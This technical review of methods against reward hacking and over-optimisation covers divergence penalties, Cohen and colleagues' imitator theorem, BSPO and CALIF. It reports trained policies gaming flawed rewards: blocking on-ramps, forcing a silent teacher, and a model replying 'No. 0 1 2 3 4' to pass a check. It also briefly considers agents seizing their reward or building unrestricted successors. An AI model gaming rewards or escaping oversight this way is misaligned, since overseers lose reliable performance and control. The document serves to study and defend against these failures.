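KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 100 million on one output in 10,000 barely raises it. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so in the worked example it is about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁸ = 10,000, compared with 0.0017 for KL.

Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy, and let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward in those units. The gain in true reward is then at least

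$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

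For example, take r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to 0.5. If the policy achieves the full 0.5, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6, or 0.17 standard deviations. If it achieves only 0.3, the bound is −0.17, and the true reward may have fallen. With this correlation, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence. With r = 0.3, it has to achieve more than about 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee an improvement, but a developer can calculate the bound for a trained policy and keep the policy only if the bound is positive.

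The bound requires both rewards to have finite variance. A 1/t² tail doesn't, so the bound doesn't cover the worked example, although a chi-squared penalty still helps there. Adding c points through errors above a threshold requires a chi-squared divergence of about c², however high the threshold, so the required divergence no longer vanishes as the errors get rarer. A policy can still gain without limit at a fixed chi-squared divergence by favouring large errors of every size, but the gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the largest error. A 1/t³ tail is also heavy but has finite variance, so the bound holds for it, while a KL penalty fails completely.

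In practice, r is also hard to estimate. Designers can have people judge a sample of the base policy's outputs, but rare errors can greatly lower the correlation without appearing in the sample. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward on everything except one output in a million, which it overrates by 10,000 standard deviations of the true reward. That output adds 100 times the true reward's variance to the variance of the error and lowers the correlation to about 0.1. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of including it. Designers who relied on the sample would set the penalty much too low.

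### Comparing states as well as actions

The standard KL penalty compares what two policies do in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare their *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The difference matters in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Even a divergence of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee anything about the true reward.

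The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but they differ when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, as coding agents do. Comparing occupancy measures instead is not enough by itself, because the theorem of Kwa and colleagues also applies to the KL divergence between them.

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell which of the two policies a situation and action came from. They used its output to estimate the density ratio, so the penalty's accuracy depends on the network's. They alternated between updating this network and updating the policy.

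They ran five experiments, each with a flawed proxy:

- In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, some self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Without a penalty, the cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast and everyone on the ramp is stuck.
- In a simulation of COVID-19, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
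- The insulin simulation is the one described above.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- A language model trains against a small reward model, and a larger one supplies the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better. Traffic and insulin are in thousands.

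| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | as for actions | as for actions |

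Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its base policy. Penalties on occupancy clearly helped with insulin, where penalties on actions brought no improvement. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less certain. It is large only in the tomato world, and for the language model the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Penalties that compared only situations, ignoring actions, gave the best pandemic result (−10.24 with KL) but one of the worst traffic results (−2.18 with chi-squared).

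These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer would have to choose the strength without knowing the true reward. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which is a reason to prefer them even where the best results are similar.

Hsu and colleagues compared the two divergences on language models by choosing among up to 1,024 sampled answers, without training the model. A KL penalty weights answers exponentially by score, and a chi-squared penalty weights them linearly. At a strength of 0.1, exponential weighting makes an answer that scores 1.0 about 148 times as likely to be chosen as an equally common one that scores 0.5, whereas linear weighting makes it about twice as likely. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, exponential weighting often improved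 accuracy at first and then reduced it as the number of samples grew. With linear weighting, accuracy did not decline but stopped improving early. Their method chooses a divergence between the two for each prompt, moving towards chi-squared when many answers score near the maximum. It reached higher accuracy than chi-squared alone, without the later decline, but its estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples.

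### Rényi divergence

KL, chi-squared and the quantilizer's cap on the density ratio all belong to one family. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. In the worked example, it is 0.0017 nats in the first case, 9.2 in the second and 18.4 in the third. Mroueh and Nitsure showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the reward gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence if the base policy's rewards have tails as thin as a normal distribution's. They also showed that Rényi divergence can give a tighter bound when more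 is known about the tail.

Zhang and colleagues extended such limits to heavier tails. They assume that the chance of a reward more than t from its average is at most 2e^(−(t/C)^θ), where C sets the scale. Here θ = 2 corresponds to a normal tail, θ = 1 to an exponential one, and anything below 1 is heavy. For any order α above 1, the gain in proxy reward is then at most

$$C\left(2^{1/\theta}\,\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+k\big]^{1/\theta}+2\right)$$

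where k depends only on α and θ. So a fixed Rényi budget allows only a finite gain, even with tails heavy enough to defeat a KL penalty. The bound is loose, since it allows a gain of at least 2C for a policy identical to the base policy. It also excludes tails like 1/t², which are heavier than the assumption permits for any θ. And because it limits only the proxy reward, it rules out runaway scores without ensuring any true improvement.

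The best policy under a Rényi limit weights each output by (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)), where r is the output's reward, and drops outputs that score below the threshold t. At α = 2, the weight rises linearly with r. As α increases, the weights above the threshold become more equal, and the policy approaches a quantilizer, which samples from the best outputs in proportion to their base probabilities.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the true reward. The small model's scores had light tails, so the researchers raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves their ranking but exaggerates the extremes. With the KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. In their attack with fragment codes, orders 2 and 4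 likewise prevented the decline seen under KL. However, they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

### The need for a capable base policy

A penalty that makes rare exploits expensive also makes rare good ideas expensive. If the base policy produces some output with probability q, a policy within a given chi-squared divergence can produce it with probability at most

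$$q+\sqrt{\chi^2\,q\,(1-q)}$$

If the base policy writes an output once in a million attempts, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 from it can write that output at most about 1% of the time. Writing it every time would require a chi-squared divergence of almost a million, but a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats. The same limit applies to good outputs, so if the output is a brilliant fix for a bug, the assistant will miss it at least 99% of the time.

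The restriction becomes severe for long tasks. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, so a policy whose improvements add 0.1 nats of KL divergence at each of 100 steps has a total KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments show some of this effect. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, while no penalised policy scored above −10.24. Some of that gap comes from the flawed proxy, but a penalty strong enough to limit the flaw's effect also kept the policies near a mediocre starting point.

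This objection is serious if designers hope to train a weak policy to do something new, but it matters less when the base policy is already good. Hsu and colleagues state as a premise that choosing among samples can work only if the base policy gives good answers a reasonable probability. An assistant that already finds the right patch in one attempt out of 20 can find it every time with a chi-squared divergence of only 19 from the base policy.

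## When the base policy only imitates trusted people

The guarantees so far are relative to a base policy. Designers would like that policy to be a person they trust, such as a careful programmer, but they only have a model that predicts what such a person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argued that this substitution can make a KL penalty nearly useless against a capable policy. Their argument doesn't assume heavy-tailed errors and holds even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

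### The gap between a person and an imitator

Suppose a trusted programmer never disables a security check, but a model trained to imitate the programmer gives that action a probability of 1%. Training a model to predict someone reduces the KL divergence from the person to the model. Here that divergence is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the programmer, because it sometimes does something the programmer never does.

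Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the *triangle inequality*, which guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the policy's divergence from the person can be infinite even if both are arbitrarily close to the imitator.

As with the rewritten test, the trained policy can do this every time, instead of 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator. More examples of the programmer's work would lower the imitator's 1%, at least in situations like those in the examples, but the theorem is about new situations.

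### Bayesian imitation and description length

A *Bayesian imitator* starts with many candidate models of the person and gives each one a weight. Whenever the person acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. If one candidate gave the action 90% and another gave it 30%, the first candidate's weight triples relative to the second's. Candidates that gave the action the same probability keep the same relative weights.

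The starting weights favour simple candidates. A candidate's *description length* is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes its predictions, and each extra bit halves its starting weight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio described the Bayesian predictor as the one that "fits the data and has a small description length". When the candidates include everything a program can compute, the method is called *Solomonoff induction*. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of careful and open-minded prediction.

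### The theorem

We can build a second candidate from any candidate that predicts the programmer well. The second makes the same predictions as the first until the first bug report about an infusion pump arrives, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn the most reward.

The new program consists of the old one plus a description of the triggering event, a description of the reward, a search procedure, and a number that determines when the search may stop. If these additions take 20 bits, the new program starts with 2⁻²⁰ of the old one's weight, or about one millionth. The programmer's past work can't change that proportion, because both programs made the same predictions about all of it.

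The same construction works for every candidate, so the modified candidates together hold at least about a millionth of the imitator's total weight. When the report about the pump arrives, they all predict the same reward-maximising behaviour. With ξ as the imitator, π\* as the reward-maximising policy, a as any sequence of later actions and Δ as the number of extra bits, this gives

$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2$$

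For 20 bits, the limit is 13.9 nats. (This follows the theorem's proof, which multiplies by log 2, although the printed theorem divides by it.) The limit holds no matter how safe the programmer is. It covers all the later behaviour, so it doesn't grow even if that behaviour continues for a year.

The total stays fixed because the imitator keeps updating as the policy acts. Suppose the ordinary candidates give each reward-maximising action a probability of one in 1,000, and the modified ones give it a probability of 1. The first action contributes about 6.9 nats and the second about 6.2. By then the modified candidates have about as much weight as the ordinary ones, so the third contributes only 0.7. Later actions contribute almost nothing, because the imitator now predicts that the person it is imitating will act this way. If the base policy were a fixed model that gave each such action a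 probability of one in 1,000, a thousand of them would add up to 6,900 nats.

A policy with a fixed divergence budget can also copy the imitator exactly, which uses none of the budget, until a simple event occurs for the first time, and then start behaving differently. A quantilizer built on the same imitator would be safer in this respect if it chose among whole courses of action, because its probability of taking any given course would be at most a fixed multiple of the imitator's.

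### Why more data helps so slowly

Cohen and colleagues describe their limit as independent of the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events to act as triggers, because an event can be unprecedented only once, and the remaining triggers take longer to describe. But they proved that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound, such as the logarithm of the logarithm.

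Some simple triggers depend only on the passage of time. After a million recorded actions, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. To describe the trigger "action number 2⁴⁰", a program mainly has to specify the number 40, which takes six binary digits, while 20 takes five. A million times more data makes the description of this kind of trigger only about one bit (0.7 nats) longer. Other simple events may happen sooner. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

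They also considered replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Total variation distance does worse, even if the base policy is the trusted person and not an imitation. They proved that a policy maximising reward within a total-variation limit makes an action more probable than the base policy does only if that action is optimal for the reward. With a limit of 0.01, the policy can move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring patch, even if the programmer would never write it. Any finite limit on KL divergence from the programmer would rule that patch out.

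### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The conversation ended after 256 word fragments. Mixtral also served as the base policy for the teacher's lines.

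The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each word fragment. The penalty no longer mattered once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy with a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation, and used PPO to train a single layer on top of Mixtral. They raised the budget gradually over the first half of training, to 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

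With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty turns take up little of the conversation, so the agent collected many of these rewards. It used much of its budget on its first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force the student into silence or change the spacing, but it used nearly all its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

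Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time. When the researchers retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The divergence per word fragment had halved, so a developer who monitored only that figure would have thought the longer conversations were closer to normal. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

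They also argued that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If a behavior appears in one conversation in 22,000, an agent that always behaves that way has a divergence of 10 nats. They thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you." This is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured how often such silences occur in Mixtral's training data.

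The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and both the model and its training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, but silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal for this reward. The experiment also had no unprecedented event to act as a trigger. It does show that a small budget can be enough to move a language model into a simple pattern that it then continues by itself.

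In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to the text itself. But summarising the agent's and Mixtral's conversations can't increase the divergence between them, so the idea would need a separate model of how summaries of real lessons read.

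### Real models and harmful rewards

Cohen and colleagues cite an argument that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share the preference for short programs. If so, a better-trained network should come closer to the Bayesian ideal, including its weakness. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites more recent work supporting the same view. Networks plausibly tend to behave this way, but the theorem requires more than that.

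The argument applies only if the imitator can predict an excellent planner's actions. Solomonoff induction can do this because its candidate programs may use any amount of computation. A network of fixed size can't run a long search for the best plan each time it predicts a word fragment. It would therefore keep assigning low probability to the steps of a plan much cleverer than any it could work out, and the divergence would keep growing. Silence is easy to predict, which helps explain why it used so little of the divergence budget. A stronger base model could predict cleverer plans, so this protection should weaken as base models improve.

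Twenty extra bits is also optimistic. A search procedure, a reward and a trigger might fit into a 100-byte program, but that is 800 bits and gives a limit of 555 nats. A total budget of 10 or 20 nats would rule this out. But over a million actions, 555 nats averages less than 0.001 nats per action, which a developer who limits only the average might well allow.

The limit also depends slightly on the data. To decide when to stop, the search uses a number equal to the target reward multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. If that history contains a billion bits of information, specifying the number to within a factor of two normally takes about 30 bits. The researchers concede that this term in the limit is hard to interpret, but it grows only with the logarithm of the history's information content, and a different proof might avoid it.

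Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward with a small divergence from the base policy. The researchers assume that such a policy is dangerous. This is reasonable for the agent they have in mind, which acts in the real world for a long time and could take control of its own reward, after which it would have reason to stop anyone from interfering. But for a model that answers mathematics problems and can't affect the grading, the highest reward just means that every answer is correct, so a weak penalty does no harm.

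The theorem also assumes that the people being imitated would avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. Language models learn from a much wider range of people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that models trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. More accurate imitation would not remove that risk.

### An imitator that asks for help

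Cohen and colleagues' remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the imitator. The new imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It ranks the candidate models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates assigns to it. If three of them give an action 44%, 22% and 11%, the imitator gives it 11%. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the choice to the person.

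As long as the true model of the person is among the candidates kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's density ratios and KL divergence are therefore at least as large against the imitator as against the person, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. If the programmer never disables the security check, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and a policy with any finite KL limit can't take it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

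The true model stays in the set of kept candidates with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million, the designers can set α to one in 100 million and be 99% sure of keeping the true model. But a program that describes a real programmer might be millions of bits long, and w would then be so small that the designers would have to keep almost every candidate. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest observing the person for a long time first, which raises the true model's weight. They offer no general way to estimate w, and they acknowledge that a set of computable candidates will often not include the true model.

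They also proved that the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help is finite, so it asks less and less often. In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million candidate models and ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of them. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to indicate how often the imitator would ask in practice.

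Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. One could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives an output. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of the person. If all the models give a harmful shortcut the same small probability, taking the lowest estimate does not reduce it.

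Such an imitator might also ask far too often. Suppose the models' predictions are so similar that the lowest probabilities add up to 0.99 at each word fragment. The imitator would still finish a 500-fragment patch without asking only 0.7% of the time, and any policy that always finished would have a divergence of at least 5 nats from it. Programmers can write the same fix in many ways, so models that predict the same fix may still differ on its wording.

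### Related proposals

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that existing models can run. It draws an output from one of several models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other models were to produce it. Suppose designers think two of three models are trustworthy but don't know which two. One model writes a particular patch containing a back door half the time, and the others would each write it once in a million attempts. The method divides the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, so it accepts that patch about six in a million times that the patch is drawn. If the method rejects a set number of draws in a row, it gives no answer.

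The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the two safest models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method will often refuse to answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as not yet robust or practical enough to deploy, and proposes excluding models that earlier rejections have shown are unsafe for a given task. Neither version helps if all the models have learned the same bad behaviour.

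*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and gradually needs less of it. The agent judges familiarity by distance from situations it has already met, and assumes that what it has learned carries over to nearby ones. That seems workable for a robot's position in a room, but it is much harder to say what counts as nearby in software, where two bug reports may read alike even though one concerns a web page and the other an infusion pump.

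Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 proposal uses the Bayesian's open-mindedness. Their agent maximises reward and receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a huge negative reward, −L, is also possible. In an unprecedented situation, it can't rule out models of the world in which the new situation brings a reward of −L at every step from then on. Like the modified candidates in the theorem, these models have predicted everything so far correctly. If they have a share p of the weight, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If p is one in a million, an L of two million is enough to trigger the handover.

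Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's own optimisation won't bring about an event with a short enough description until a mentor has done so. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from its mentors. In the long run, it does about as well as the best of them at almost every step. The guarantee is useful only if the mentors act safely even in situations that are new to them. The agent cannot be computed exactly, and nobody has yet tested an approximation. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the restriction, and a mentor might be unable to stop the successor by taking over the original agent.

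### Ordinary goals by unfamiliar means

On LessWrong, one commenter objected that imitating trusted people works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't, which would require a more direct definition of good and bad. Another commenter doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, because a designer who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too.

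The reply was that rewards generalise further than behaviour does. A person can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if the person would never have taken some of the steps. This is right when the goal is clear and the steps do no harm. But rewarding only the cure requires trusting that the reward accounts for any harm the steps do, and the penalty was included because designers can't be sure of that.

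Cohen and colleagues accept that their method limits performance. They think it could lead to decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but they have no plan for getting the best performance possible. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also limited, because it treats good and bad novelties alike. It can't pursue an outcome that is simple to describe and that none of its mentors can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can first verify that those mentors are safe.

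## Drawing an explicit boundary: supported outputs, likelihood bands and calibrated limits

Designers who penalize distance from a base policy have to guess how much distance is safe. Several recent methods instead use data to decide which outputs to allow. The data may be the reward model's training examples, the likelihood of ordinary answers, or records of which outputs did harm.

### Word fragments found in the reward model's data

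Dai and colleagues based a training method, *Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization* (BSPO), on their boundary around the reward model's training data. They estimate μ(a|s), the probability that word fragment a follows the text s in that data. An answer is *supported* if every fragment in it has a probability above zero.

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next fragment with a layer that outputs a score. To get the estimate, Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train the network to predict the text of the comparison data as well as the preferences. This hardly affected the accuracy of the scores and added little computation. In practice, they treat a fragment as unsupported if its estimated probability is below about 0.0001.

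They then checked whether the reward model does worse outside the boundary. They paired answers that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. A larger gold model, standing in for people, labelled the better answer in each pair. The reward model agreed with it on 75.9% of the pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of those with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. In two repeats, the gap was 16 points and 9 points. Even inside the boundary, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the pairs. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so part of the gap may have arisen because optimisation had already selected answers that the reward model overrates.

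### How BSPO keeps the policy inside

BSPO doesn't change the reward model's scores. It changes the *value function*, an estimate of the reward the policy can still expect after writing a given fragment. With Q as the value, r as the reward, s′ as the text after adding fragment a, and γ as the weight on later rewards, the rule is

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

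The first line is the standard definition. The second gives every unsupported fragment the lowest possible value, whatever score the finished answer would have received. In the experiments this value was −15.

The low value also lowers the value of earlier fragments. Suppose a supported fragment would lead to a reward of 5, but half the time the policy follows it with an unsupported fragment, which has a value of −15. Ignoring γ, the supported fragment's value is then (5 − 15)/2 = −5. Once the policy stops writing the unsupported fragment, the value returns to 5. A KL penalty, by contrast, keeps discouraging good answers as long as they are more probable under the policy than under the base policy.

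Dai and colleagues proved that a policy trained with these values improves every round until it is the best policy that uses only supported fragments. In each round of the idealised procedure, the policy switches to the highest-valued fragment in every situation, which is always a supported one. When the policy writes only supported fragments, their values are the ordinary, correct ones, so switching to a higher-valued fragment can't reduce the expected reward. The first round is an exception, because the policy may lose reward it had been earning from unsupported fragments.

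The theorem requires exact values, exact knowledge of which fragments are supported, and a complete switch to the best fragment at each round, whereas real training uses estimates and small PPO updates. More importantly, the theorem only guarantees improvement in the average *proxy* reward. If the reward model overrates some supported answer, that guaranteed improvement moves the policy towards exploiting the error.

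Checking one fragment at a time also allows some very strange answers. A fragment with a probability of 1% is a hundred times above the threshold, but an answer made of 500 such fragments has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The whole answer might resemble nothing that anyone compared, even though each fragment would have some precedent in the data.

### Results against PPO and other methods

In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model had labelled the 30,000 examples used to fit the reward models. They compared their method with PPO alone, PPO with a KL penalty, two ways of combining four reward models, and a method that holds the proxy reward at the level where earlier runs had started to go wrong.

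With most of these methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, as is usual with over-optimisation. With BSPO it kept rising and finished highest for all three reward models. The number of unsupported fragments per answer rose sharply in the over-optimised runs but stayed low under BSPO. BSPO's gold reward was also still rising at KL divergences from the starting model where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to decline. This is good evidence that distance from the base policy is a poor measure of when to trust a reward model. Combining reward models helped less than BSPO, probably because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes on unfamiliar text.

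For a test closer to real use, the researchers replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o preferred the BSPO policy's answers over those of the starting model 57.5% of the time after 79 training steps and 61.5% after 158. Over the same interval, PPO's figure fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, and the figure for using the lowest score from several reward models fell from 53.2% to 51.8%. BSPO also did best when the researchers corrupted 15% of the training labels, although every method lost some gold reward.

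None of this helps much with an unfamiliar prompt. If no comparison involved an infusion pump, the data may contain no supported answer to the hospital's bug report. Dai and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### CALIF and the two ends of the likelihood band

A reward can be wrong even when no learned model is involved. The benchmark IFBench takes ordinary requests and adds requirements that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that DeepSeek V4 Pro met this requirement by replying only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a request for an explanation. The program gave it full marks. Language model judges rated the reply 2.00 out of 10 and rated the same model's answer without the requirement 9.33.

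Training on the program's verdict encourages such replies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y given a request x and requirements c is proportional to

$$p(c\mid y,x)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor is the chance that the answer meets the requirements, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

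The obvious repair is to add a bonus for likelihood, but the policy can collect that bonus by repeating itself. Likelihood here is the average log-probability per fragment that the frozen reference policy gives the answer when shown only the request. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to seeing it again, so repetition can raise the average without making the answer any better. The silent teacher in the previous section exploited the same weakness.

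Yoon and colleagues therefore limit the bonus to a band in a method called CALIF. Before training, the reference policy answers each request twice, once with the requirements and once without. They score both answers against the request alone, which gives a lower limit ℓ₀ from the first and an upper limit ℓ₁ from the second. For a new answer with likelihood ℓ that meets a share v of the requirements, the reward is

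$$r=\begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le \ell\le \ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

An answer inside the band that meets no requirement gets no reward. The lower limit is the quality the model could already manage with the requirements in place, and the upper limit is how natural its answer sounds without any constraints. An answer above the upper limit is suspiciously predictable, so it loses its whole reward. An answer below the band loses only the bonus. That small loss can still matter under GRPO, the training algorithm, because when several answers in a group pass the program's check, training favours the ones that earned the bonus.

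### What the band costs

Yoon and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with and without each limit. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers.

| Reward used in training | Requirements met | Quality out of 10 | Average log-likelihood | Length in fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's check only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
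| Band without its lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Band without its upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Full band | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the policy writes short answers that pass the check but contain almost no information. Answers get longer and more predictable when the upper limit is removed, and their quality falls. The effect is strongest with the unlimited bonus, where answers average more than three times their original length and are full of repeated phrases. Only the full band improves both measures, although the 0.03 gain in quality is negligible.

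The full band keeps only about a third of the gain in requirements met (6.6 of 19.2 points). Some of the lost gain had no value, since it included replies like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". A stronger KL penalty did worse. When the researchers raised its coefficient until quality returned to 3.98, the model met only 23.0% of the requirements.

Across five model settings, ordinary training raised the average share of requirements met from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Training with the band raised the share to 34.6% and quality to 4.59. On three other benchmarks, models trained with the band beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained the ordinary way did so in 14. Setting the limits from eight sampled answers instead of one made little difference.

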